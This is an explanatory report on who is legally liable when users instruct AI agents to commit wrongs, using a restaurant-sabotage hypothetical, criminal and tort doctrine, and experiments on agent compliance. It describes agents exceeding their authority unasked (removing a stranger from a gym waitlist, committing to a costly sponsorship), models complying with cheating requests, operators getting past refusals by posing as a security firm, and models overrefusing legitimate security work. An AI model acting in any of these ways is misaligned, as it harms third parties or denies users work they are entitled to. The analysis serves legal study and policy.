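# Legal liability and regulation for AI agents that carry out users' unethical instructions

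## What must the law decide when a user tells an AI agent to do wrong?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using websites, accounts or code, with little step-by-step human direction. Someone who wants to break into a computer, cheat a customer or harass a former partner can tell an agent to do it, and tests show that agents often comply. When harm follows, the law must decide who is liable: the person who gave the instruction, the business that runs the agent, or the company that built the underlying model. It must also decide which kind of liability applies, because prison sentences, damages and regulatory fines come from different bodies of law, each with its own conditions.

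Little of this has reached the courts. A 2026 article in the Solicitors Journal reviewed decisions from common-law countries and found none that directly addressed AI agents. In the United States, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and "whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct those models to do" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

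### The agent and the people around it

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can turn one sentence from a user into a long run of steps that no human reviews. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a user who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. A user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may do nothing further, while the agent searches the airlines, compares prices, enters the payment details and buys the ticket. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a general-purpose model does the planning, and surrounding software, known as scaffolding, connects it to tools such as a memory and a web browser. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers agents that delegate tasks to other agents.

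An unethical instruction to an AI agent can involve four parties. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model. The deployer is the business that builds the model into a service or runs an agent in its own work. The user gives the agent its instructions. The third party suffers the harm and has no contract with any of the others. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by a working group of lawyers convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separately lists the firms that supply the agent's tools and the platforms on which others build agents. One company often fills several of these roles. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, which lets anyone run or alter it. A user who runs such an open-weight model at home may have no deployer.

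Developers, deployers and users can agree by contract who bears which risk. These contracts do little to protect third parties, since ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Much of the argument about agents therefore concerns duties that the law imposes whether or not anyone agreed to them.

An AI agent cannot itself be held liable, because it is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being, or a body such as a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no such status there, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects much the same in the United States, and adds that an agent can neither pay damages nor appear in court. Some scholars would give agents legal duties of their own,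 but for now a prosecutor or claimant has to bring the case against a human or a company.

The lawyers in IMDA's group thought that when an agent does as its user says, existing doctrine can "look through" the agent to the user, because its conduct gives effect to the user's intention. They thought the difficulty begins when an agent departs from its instructions or carries them out in an unexpected way. On that reasoning, Hayum's doubt applies more to the companies than to a user who orders something plainly criminal.

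### A restaurant and its rival

An invented case shows how much turns on the instruction. A restaurant owner uses a commercial AI agent. A rival restaurant loses 40,000 dollars when the agent gets into its reservation system and cancels its bookings. The loss is the same in three versions of the story:

- Version A: the owner gives the agent a stolen password to the rival's system and orders the cancellations.
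- Version B: the owner tells the agent to empty the rival's tables by any means, and the agent picks the method.
- Version C: the owner asks only for more customers, and the agent cancels the rival's bookings unasked.

The owner is the user and the rival is the third party. The company that sells the agent is the deployer, and the developer is the company whose model it runs on. (The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" differently, for those who use an AI system professionally, so under that Act the word would fit the restaurant owner.)

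The subject here is deliberate misuse, in which a user intends the wrong or knowingly accepts that the agent will do it. Versions A and B are examples, and Version C is included for contrast.

Cases like Version A have happened. In September 2025, the AI developer Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, a paper by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, lists this operation first among known attacks.

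The nearest parallel to version C comes from Australia, where news broke in August 2026 that an AI agent had removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, the user had not explicitly approved the step and the agent could not undo it. The user was fourth on the list and had asked whether the agent could move him to the top, according to the account reproduced in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). The parallel is imperfect because the owner in version C never mentions the rival.

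Version B is awkward because the owner chooses the end and leaves the means to the agent. Yao treats this division as the central problem of agent liability, and would ask at what point the agent went beyond the task the user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. His goal was harmless, and it is easy to believe that he never authorised the expense. The restaurant owner's goal is itself harmful, and "by any means" is about as wide an authorisation as anyone could give. It is still arguable whether the owner meant it, and whether the owner had a break-in in mind.

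Much of the recent official work is closer to version C. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement by leading practitioners and academics, covers only non-deliberate harms. IMDA's group uses as its main hypothetical an agent that hacks a cloud provider to get its user into a popular class, despite her standing instruction to ask before any high-impact step. For versions A and B, one has to turn to older and more general law.

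### Punishment, compensation and duties in advance

Criminal law punishes wrongdoers, while civil liability mainly compensates the people they injure. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison. In a civil case, the injured person sues and typically has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The most important branch of civil liability for a stranger like the rival is tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Tort can also punish. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that American courts can add punitive damages to compensation when a defendant has behaved especially badly.

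Regulation sets duties for companies in advance, and an authority can penalise a company for neglecting them without waiting for a victim to sue. The best-known example is the EU's AI Act. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports, from the taskforce's consultation, that the Act contains extensive regulatory measures but does not address private-law liability. A fine under the Act would not compensate the rival.

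All three can apply to the same conduct. In version A, a prosecutor may charge the owner, the rival may sue for its 40,000 dollars, and a regulator may ask what the deployer had done to detect abuse. These cases can end differently. An owner can go to prison but have no money to pay the rival, or can avoid conviction but still lose the civil case, which requires less proof.

### Wrong but legal

Some unethical instructions break no law. Suppose a son tells his agent to write to his sick father every week with invented stories of business trips, so that the son never has to visit. Most people would call that cruel. In the United States and England, it is ordinarily neither a crime nor grounds for a lawsuit, because lying is not illegal in itself and the son gains no money or property from it. If he used the same stories to get his father to pay for the imaginary flights, he would be committing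 fraud.

A developer may train its agent to refuse the son anyway, but that is the company's own choice about its product. The distinction also affects what counts as a failure of the law. The Law Commission observes that not every harm leads to civil liability even when humans do everything themselves, so the fact that nobody is liable for something an AI system did does not show that the law needs reform. The question is whether the result defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability. It probably does not in the case of the son's letters, but that would be much harder to argue if the rival in version A could recover nothing from anyone.

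### State of mind, care and cause

For most crimes, the prosecution must prove a state of mind as well as a forbidden act. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) uses a glass on a crowded rooftop to illustrate the four mental states that American law usually distinguishes, from most to least blameworthy. A customer who throws the glass at someone below, hoping to hit them, acts purposely. One who drops it over the edge without wanting to hurt anyone, but practically certain that it will hit somebody, acts knowingly. One who leaves it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall, acts recklessly. One who leaves it there without noticing a risk that any reasonable person would have seen acts negligently. For a few offences, such as some that involve explosives or toxic substances, the state of mind is irrelevant.

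In version A, the owner intends the wrong. In version C, the owner is at most careless in failing to notice a danger, which is not enough for most serious crimes. Version B falls somewhere between. The owner wants the rival's tables empty but may not have thought about break-ins, so guilt may depend on whether the offence requires knowledge of that step or only awareness of a risk.

Only a person's state of mind counts, not the agent's. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements sell better and starts making them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly, but it may be hard to prove that anyone at the company knew of the false statements or unreasonably ran a risk they were aware of. If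 no one did, there is no crime, although investors have been deceived. An executive who had told the system to lie would have had the required state of mind. To convict the company itself, a court generally has to attribute some person's state of mind to it.

Negligence is also a tort, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures a small child after its makers had trained it to avoid people and tested it exhaustively. Such an injury is foreseeable, however unlikely, because the robot shares a home with the child. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they did not breach their duty and do not have to pay damages.

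The rival's 40,000 dollars in lost revenue is also a purely financial loss, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses. This most affects a claim that the developer or deployer was careless. In versions A and B, the rival can instead allege an intentional wrong by the owner.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. For example, the seller of a defective product must pay an injured buyer no matter how careful the seller was. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so the makers of the household robot would not automatically lose under this rule either. Whether strict liability will apply to AI companies is disputed. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks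 that under current law American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards (the measures that make an agent refuse, limit what it can do, or detect and stop abuse).

Causation has two parts. A court asks whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did, and then whether the link is close enough to justify liability, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. In negligence, the defendant need only have been able to foresee the type of harm, not how it came about. IMDA's group discussed a company that sets an agent to trade and never imagines that it will steal from other people's accounts. The company could still foresee that trading might cause financial loss. Surprise at the method would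 help an owner who says "by any means" even less, because empty tables are the harm the owner asked for.

The second part is harder to prove against the companies behind the agent. Without the model there would have been no cancellations, so the "but for" test is easy to meet. But a later event, which American lawyers call a superseding cause, can break the chain of causation and relieve an earlier careless party of liability. In versions A and B, the developer and the deployer can both argue that the owner's decision to ruin a competitor was such a cause.

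## How readily do AI agents carry out unethical instructions?

In experiments published in 2025, leading AI models carried out almost every instruction to cheat at a game for a few cents. Models released in 2026 refuse most, but by no means all, instructions to write malware or spy on people. Refusals matter because a timely one can prevent harm. In version A of the restaurant case, the agent might have saved the rival's bookings by refusing to use the stolen password, whatever the owner intended.

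### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, grouped into four studies, on what people ask machines to do and whether the machines do it. The first two studies used the die-roll task, a standard test of dishonesty in behavioural science. A participant watches ten die rolls on a screen and reports each one, earning as many cents as the number reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

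In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it:

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
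| Training examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports (honest, partly dishonest, or all sixes) for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a machine used it, whichever method it came with, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

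Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that cheating feels less wrong when people can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie, whereas writing rules means explicitly telling the machine to, for example, report a six when the die shows a one. The data fit this explanation, but the dial was a crude measure because six of its seven settings counted as dishonest, so a person who moved it one notch away from accuracy was classed as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers instead measured how far the reports were from the truth, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial. The dial also controlled a very simple program, which was very different from a modern AI agent.

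The third study tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people instruct agents. Its 390 participants each wrote one note for a human agent and another for an AI. About a quarter of the notes asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules, and people asked for no more cheating from the AI than from the human. The 85% figure from the dial shows what can happen when a service lets users ask for a result without specifying the method, so it doesn't imply that 85% of users will cheat as soon as they have an agent.

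### Asking a person and asking a model

The larger difference was in how often humans and the AI complied. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as human agents and paid them up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer of the note wanted, so refusing cost them money. Even so, they complied with only 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 complied with 93%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research. The release gives "please cheat for the maximum" as part of a typical request. Swapping the notes, so that the AI received those meant for humans and vice versa, did not change the result.

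Köbis and colleagues then gave four models the requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, complied 79% of the time. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

The fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human agents obeyed 26% of the time and AI agents 61%, with each of the four models obeying more than half the time.

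That gap comes from people's greater tendency to comply only in part. In this task, humans and the AI refused outright equally often, declaring the full income in 35% of cases. But another 39% of the human responses declared part of the income, compared with only 4% of the AI's.

The researchers also tried six safeguards by testing three short messages in two places each. The first message was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm are wrong, the second said that misreporting die-roll outcomes was dishonest, and the third prohibited it: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They added each message either to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes and the user normally never sees, or to the end of the user's message.

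In the die-roll task, any of the six safeguards was enough to make GPT-4 mostly honest. For the three newer models, full cheating remained the most common response under every safeguard except the flat ban at the end of the user's message. That ban also worked best in the tax task, where the milder messages in the same position made every model except Llama mostly honest. The specific reminder had no detectable effect in this task when it was in the system prompt.

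This is awkward for anyone who hopes to fix the problem cheaply. No dishonest user will add a ban to their own request. A deployer's software could add one automatically, as the researchers' did, but it would have to anticipate the particular wrong. A general rule in the system prompt would be far easier to apply across millions of tasks, and it did much less. (Whether a company that relies on weak safeguards is negligent is a separate legal question.)

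None of these experiments measures anyone's readiness to commit a serious crime. Cheating on every roll gained a participant 25 cents, nobody risked punishment, and in the die-roll task the money came only from the research budget. Earlier work has linked cheating in this task to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, so the results support conclusions about petty dishonesty but provide little evidence about extortion. Most people who would misreport a die roll would never hack a competitor, and professional fraudsters don't need to delegate through a dial to feel comfortable committing fraud.

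The results for the models are also hard to generalize to real agents. The models only had to report numbers, whereas a real agent might have to keep a fraud going through dozens of steps. Developers also work much harder to make models refuse to produce malware than to make them report die rolls honestly. The models complied less often in the tax task, so the type of wrongdoing may matter. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tax evasion may have prompted more caution because the rules against it are so familiar.

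### What newer agents refuse

Developers now test for more serious wrongs and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested the model ten times on each of 61 coding requests that break the company's usage policy, such as requests to create malware or software for monitoring people without their consent. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 5, another recent model, refused 83.6%.

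A second test covered 112 harmful computer-use tasks, including surveillance and large-scale abuse. This time Opus 5 refused more often than Mythos 5.1, at 93.75% versus 85.7%. Anthropic has since released a successor, which it presented in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These rates are hard to translate into a user's chances of success. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so a real user of Fable 5.1 should get less through in fields such as cybersecurity, where separate programs screen requests to the model. But a real user can rephrase a request and try again. An average refusal rate of 90% could mean that a few requests nearly always work or that most requests work occasionally, and retrying would help more in the second case. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate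 with misuse and to believe users' claims of authorisation that it cannot check.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers adjust their approach after each reply, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tests than earlier OpenAI models. In separate tests of agents, which score actions as well as the final answer, it handled harmful requests, including requests to commit fraud or help plan a violent attack, more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built its tests around cases that existing models handled badly, so the scores do not show how often ordinary misuse succeeds.

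These results need to be read alongside what the model can do. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction, if it has suitable tools and access. Failing to refuse one request for such an attack could do far more harm than misreporting a die roll.

Higher refusal rates can also hinder legitimate work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. A security firm testing a client's network may make much the same requests as an attacker, and a developer whose model refuses both will lose the firm's business.

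All of these are companies' tests of their own products, run on models with their refusal training intact. Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 with much of that training left out to test political manipulation on simulated social media. That version scored 29.5 out of 32 at running a campaign to discourage people from voting, a task the finished model refused. A user with some technical skill may be able to remove the refusals from an open-weight model while keeping its abilities.

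### Criminals who have used agents

Some criminals have got commercial agents to help them commit crimes. In August 2025, Anthropic published a threat report about a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent helped decide what data to take and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Some of the ransom demands exceeded 500,000 dollars.

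The espionage operation that Anthropic detected the following month relied on its agent even more heavily. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with human operators stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The operation had roughly thirty targets and succeeded against a small number of them. To get past the model's training, the operators posed as a security firm carrying out defensive tests, a claim that is hard for a model to check.

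A developer caught these cases on its own service. They prove that deliberate misuse of agents happens and can be serious, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### An accomplice that does not refuse

A crime that needs helpers is harder to commit when the helpers can refuse. If the restaurant owner asked an employee to break into the rival's system, the employee might refuse or call the police, out of conscience or fear of prison. An employee who did take part might later testify against the owner. If an AI agent complies, the owner avoids the risk of a refusal or a call to the police, and a prosecutor can't use fear of prison to win the agent's cooperation. The experiments provide evidence only about refusal, since the human agents in them had nobody to report to and nothing to fear from complying.

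Köbis and colleagues expect the amount of wrongdoing to grow even if people ask no more of machines than of humans, because delegating becomes easier and more frequent. They also mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence, which could counter this growth. Unlike a quiet word with an employee, an order typed into a commercial agent may leave a record on a company's servers. Anthropic uncovered both of its cases by monitoring for abuse. That protection largely disappears if the user runs an open-weight model at home.

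Users can also choose agents that are more willing to comply. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A high refusal rate in the best models does little to stop someone who is free to choose a worse one, so refusals by leading products cannot replace holding users legally accountable.

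### Wrongs that the user never names

Broad goals create a different problem, because a user can get an agent to do something wrong without asking for it. In version B, the owner wants empty tables "by any means" and never mentions a break-in. The people who turned the dial to profit were in a similar position on a tiny scale. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, describes "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

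Businesses have given software goals of this kind for years. Köbis and colleagues cite a ride-hailing algorithm, tasked with maximising profit, that urged drivers to relocate to create artificial price surges. They also cite rental-pricing software marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Department of Justice sued over that software in 2024, alleging unlawful price-fixing. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, probably nobody explicitly told such systems to cheat. Köbis and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid interfaces that let users easily claim they did not know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

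Written instructions can also be ambiguous. In the die-roll study, about 25% of the notes were requests to cheat according to the people who wrote them, compared with 40% according to independent readers, mostly because the readers saw more requests for partial cheating. The writers may have played down their own dishonesty, as the researchers acknowledge, or the readers may have been too suspicious. A prosecutor whose only evidence was the owner's message to the agent would have to persuade a court that it was a request to cheat, and whether that would prove criminal intent depends on the offence.

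## When does the user commit a crime through an AI agent?

A user who orders an agent to commit a crime, as the restaurant owner does in version A, is normally guilty of the crime the agent carries out. This follows from ordinary criminal law, without any special rule for AI. The user's liability is less clear when the agent never carries out the order, or when the user asks for a result and leaves the method open.

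### Puppets and tools

Under the rule of innocent agency, someone who commits an offence through a person or thing that cannot be guilty counts as having done it personally. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains the rule using Saunders and Archer, a sixteenth-century English case. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and, not knowing it was poisoned, gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife was not guilty, but Saunders was guilty of murder, although he had not given the child the apple himself.

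To use the rule, a prosecutor must show that the intermediary performed the forbidden act but cannot be guilty of it, perhaps because of youth, insanity or ignorance of the facts. The prosecutor must also show that the defendant caused the act and had the state of mind that the offence requires (the mental element). Krook quotes a textbook that calls such an intermediary "a puppet".

In version A, the agent logs in to the rival's system and cancels the bookings. The agent cannot be guilty because it is not a legal person. The owner caused the cancellations by ordering them, wanted them to happen and knew the password was stolen. The American federal version of the rule, section 2 of title 18 of the US Code, applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves.

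A user does not escape liability by tricking the agent. In Cogan and Leak (1976), a husband had persuaded a drunken friend to have sex with his wife, who did not consent. The English Court of Appeal quashed the friend's conviction for rape because he might have believed she consented, but it upheld the husband's conviction for his part in the rape because he knew she did not. Similarly, the hackers who told Anthropic's model that they were a security firm running tests knew their story was false, whether or not the story deceived the model.

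A court may not need the doctrine of innocent agency to convict a user who commits a crime through software. The doctrine developed for human intermediaries, whose own choices might otherwise seem to break the link between the defendant and the crime. The court could instead treat the software as a tool, as it would a burglar's crowbar.

### Version A under US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. One of its offences applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information as a result. Another applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and as a result "intentionally causes damage without authorization". Damage includes making data unavailable, so it should cover wiping out a restaurant's bookings. The second offence fits agents especially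 well because an owner who orders the cancellations knowingly causes the agent to send commands to the rival's system.

The prosecutor must also prove what the owner knew about the access. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Justice Department guidance that the accused must have been "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized" when gaining access. In version A, the stolen password is enough to prove this awareness. An owner who honestly thought the rival had shared the password would have a defence, even if the agent had come across signs that it was stolen.

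Prosecutors have already used the Act against the author of a program that found its own targets. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that broke into computers on the early internet and copied itself from one to the next. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed many computers. A jury convicted him, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991. The court held that the Act, as it then stood, required prosecutors to prove that Morris intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Morris had written the program to break into computers, though he did not choose each one or follow each break-in.

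More recently, people have gone to prison for crimes they committed partly with AI. James Florence, of Massachusetts, stalked more than half a dozen women over 16 years. According to the US Department of Justice, he programmed at least three AI chatbots with one victim's name, image and personal details to hold sexually explicit conversations with strangers. The chatbots impersonated a university professor and invited men to her home, according to The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025). Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. In July 2025, a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, the Department of Justice announced.

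James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, received a 15-year sentence after pleading guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. His crimes included distributing real and AI-generated sexual images and threatening several people. Meigs Independent Press' *Columbus man sentenced to 15 years for cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent.

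Both men pleaded guilty, so no court had to rule on the software's role in their crimes. The tools were also more limited than a modern agent. Florence's chatbots were the closest to one, because they kept talking to strangers in his victim's name without him having to write each message.

### An order to use any means

In version B, the owner tells the agent to empty the rival's tables by any means, and the agent decides to break into the reservation system. The owner could legally empty those tables by offering better food or lower prices. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the crime is the break-in, so the prosecutor has to connect the owner's state of mind to it. The choice of method hardly matters when someone tells a hired killer to use any means, because the killing itself is the crime.

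| State of mind | What the owner thought when giving the order | Enough for unauthorised access under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Wanted the agent to break in, at least if nothing else worked | Yes, though an "if necessary" intention leaves room for argument |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain that it would break in | Probably |
| Wilful blindness | Thought a break-in highly likely and took steps to avoid finding out | Arguable |
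| Recklessness | Realised that it might break in and went ahead anyway | No |
| Negligence | Never thought about it | No |

The prosecutor's best argument is probably that the owner had a conditional intention. The US Supreme Court accepted that kind of intention as sufficient in Holloway v. United States (1999), a carjacking case in which the robbers planned to hurt drivers only if they resisted. An owner who thinks "hack them if you have to" has a similar plan. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the owner had hacking in mind as a possible means.

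Wilful blindness to a fact can substitute for knowledge of it, such as knowledge that a password is stolen. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the Supreme Court required that a person believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. It is less clear that wilful blindness can substitute for an intention to gain access at all.

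Recklessness has only a limited role in the Act. One offence covers recklessly causing damage, but only if the person intentionally gained unauthorised access. The owner who merely saw a risk of a break-in would not meet that intent requirement.

Other crimes do not require intent. In England, a person can be guilty of harassment if they ought to have known that their conduct amounted to it. A man who tells an agent to do "whatever it takes" to get his former partner to reply might therefore be guilty if it sends her 300 messages, even if he never imagined it would send so many. The prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that the messages were his conduct.

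### Reading intent from the prompts

A prosecutor would have to infer most of this from the owner's exchange with the agent. "By any means" is weak evidence on its own, since managers often say such things about sales targets. Other messages could be much stronger evidence. If the agent asks permission to use a leaked password and the owner agrees, the case changes from version B to version A. If the agent refuses to break into another company's system and the owner rephrases the request until it complies, the owner can hardly claim not to have considered a break-in. Telling the agent to leave its methods out of its reports would suggest wilful blindness.

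The mental element must also exist when the defendant acts. An owner who learns of the break-in only from the agent's later report does not become guilty of it by being pleased. If the owner then tells the agent to do the same again, however, they have knowingly ordered the second break-in.

Such evidence is useful only if someone has kept it. Krook suggests that courts can stop users from deleting their chats, citing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. But the preservation order in that case was directed at OpenAI and would not protect records on a user's own computer.

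Vague prompts can still lead to serious crimes. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an inexperienced hacker breached 14 companies with help from two coding agents. Someone who breaches one company after another will struggle to claim that the agent misunderstood them, even if their prompts were vague.

It may become harder to plead ignorance as people learn what agents do. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues this about AI companies whose agents hacked other organisations without being told to. The first company might say it did not know this could happen, but Kajunju thinks nobody can say that after several incidents. A prosecutor could try the same argument against a user whose agent had hacked before, but it seems hasty to me to call the user's awareness of that risk knowledge.

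Someone who knows that agents sometimes hack is aware of a risk, which amounts to recklessness. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act "as the statute exists today" to address the companies' incidents.

### A place in a gym class

The Australian whose agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list had a far more innocent aim than the restaurant owner. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he first asked the agent, which ran on OpenClaw software, to book his classes. It found a way around the gym's limits and booked them months ahead. When he asked whether it could also move him up the waiting list, it removed the person in first place, which moved him up to third. The booking software allowed this because it did not properly check who was cancelling a reservation. He asked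 the agent to put the person back, without success.

On this account, a hacking charge would be weak. Australia's basic federal offence of unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data requires the person to intend the access or modification and to know that it is unauthorised. Asking whether something is possible does not amount to ordering it, and his attempt to reverse the cancellation suggests that he had not wanted it. However, according to the account that Schneier reproduces, the agent had already told him that it could book classes further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow. A prosecutor could argue that he therefore knew it might break the rules again, but that would show recklessness at most.

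Information Age mentions no criminal charge. It reports that some people were sceptical of the story, partly because the man works for a company that sells AI products.

If an agent hacks someone without any instruction to do so, as in version C, there may be nobody to convict. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his warning and also covers bills in Congress that would put more liability on developers.

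### Orders that the agent never carries out

Suppose the agent in version A refuses, and the rival loses nothing. If the owner had asked an employee to break in, the request could be a crime in many American states even if the employee refused. This crime is solicitation, asking another person to commit an offence and intending that they do so. If the employee had agreed, both might be guilty of conspiracy, an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime.

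Neither solicitation nor conspiracy fits an order to a machine. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines solicitation as a request to "another person". The federal solicitation law uses the same words and covers only crimes involving physical force, so it would not apply to a request for hacking even if the request were made to a human. In England, a conspirator must agree with "any other person or persons". Some American states will convict someone of conspiring with an undercover officer who only pretends to agree, but the officer is still a person.

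Krook suggests that a user who merely orders an AI to commit a crime could be liable as an accessory or for conspiracy. But conspiracy is hard to reconcile with Krook's statement elsewhere in the paper that at least two users must agree. An accessory helps or encourages an offence that someone else commits, and an AI agent cannot commit an offence. Innocent agency is a sounder basis for convicting the user if the crime takes place.

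If the agent does not carry out the instruction, the prosecutor will probably have to rely on attempt. American courts commonly ask whether the defendant took a substantial step towards the crime, and English courts ask whether the act was "more than merely preparatory". A request to a human often fails these tests because the human still has to decide whether to act. An order to an agent is more like pulling the trigger of a gun that jams, since the owner has nothing left to do. The Model Penal Code supports this comparison by listing "soliciting an innocent agent" among the acts that can count as a substantial step. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes attempts, so an owner who hands over a stolen password and orders the cancellations could be guilty even if the agent refuses.

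Earlier steps may not be a crime. Suppose the owner plans to break into the rival's system, has the agent look for weak points, and then loses interest. Two people who agreed on the same plan and did the same research could be guilty of conspiracy. But the owner has not agreed with anyone, and a court might well see the research as mere preparation. An agent can therefore give a lone offender much of the help that a team would, without the legal risk of recruiting one.

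English hacking law leaves less of a gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. The person need not gain access. An owner who orders an agent to break into a system causes the computer running the agent to perform a function, so the owner may have committed the offence even if the agent refuses.

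### When the agent hires people

Krook is mainly concerned about agents that plan a crime and hire people for the physical work through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. A newer site, RentAHuman, exists specifically for agents to hire people. In one listing from February 2026, an agent tried to hire someone to bring its user a Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. Krook gives the example of a terrorist whose agent hires people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place and buy tickets to it. Each errand is legal, and someone who runs only one of them has no reason to suspect an attack.

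Innocent agency can cover this if the user ordered the attack. The people running the errands are in the position of Saunders's wife, and the extra intermediary does not protect the user. Something similar happened when Florence's chatbots invited strangers to the professor's home. A worker who learns of the plan and helps anyway can also be guilty, and one who suspects it but deliberately avoids asking may be too. If a worker is guilty, the prosecutor could charge a user who wanted the agent to recruit accomplices with solicitation or conspiracy.

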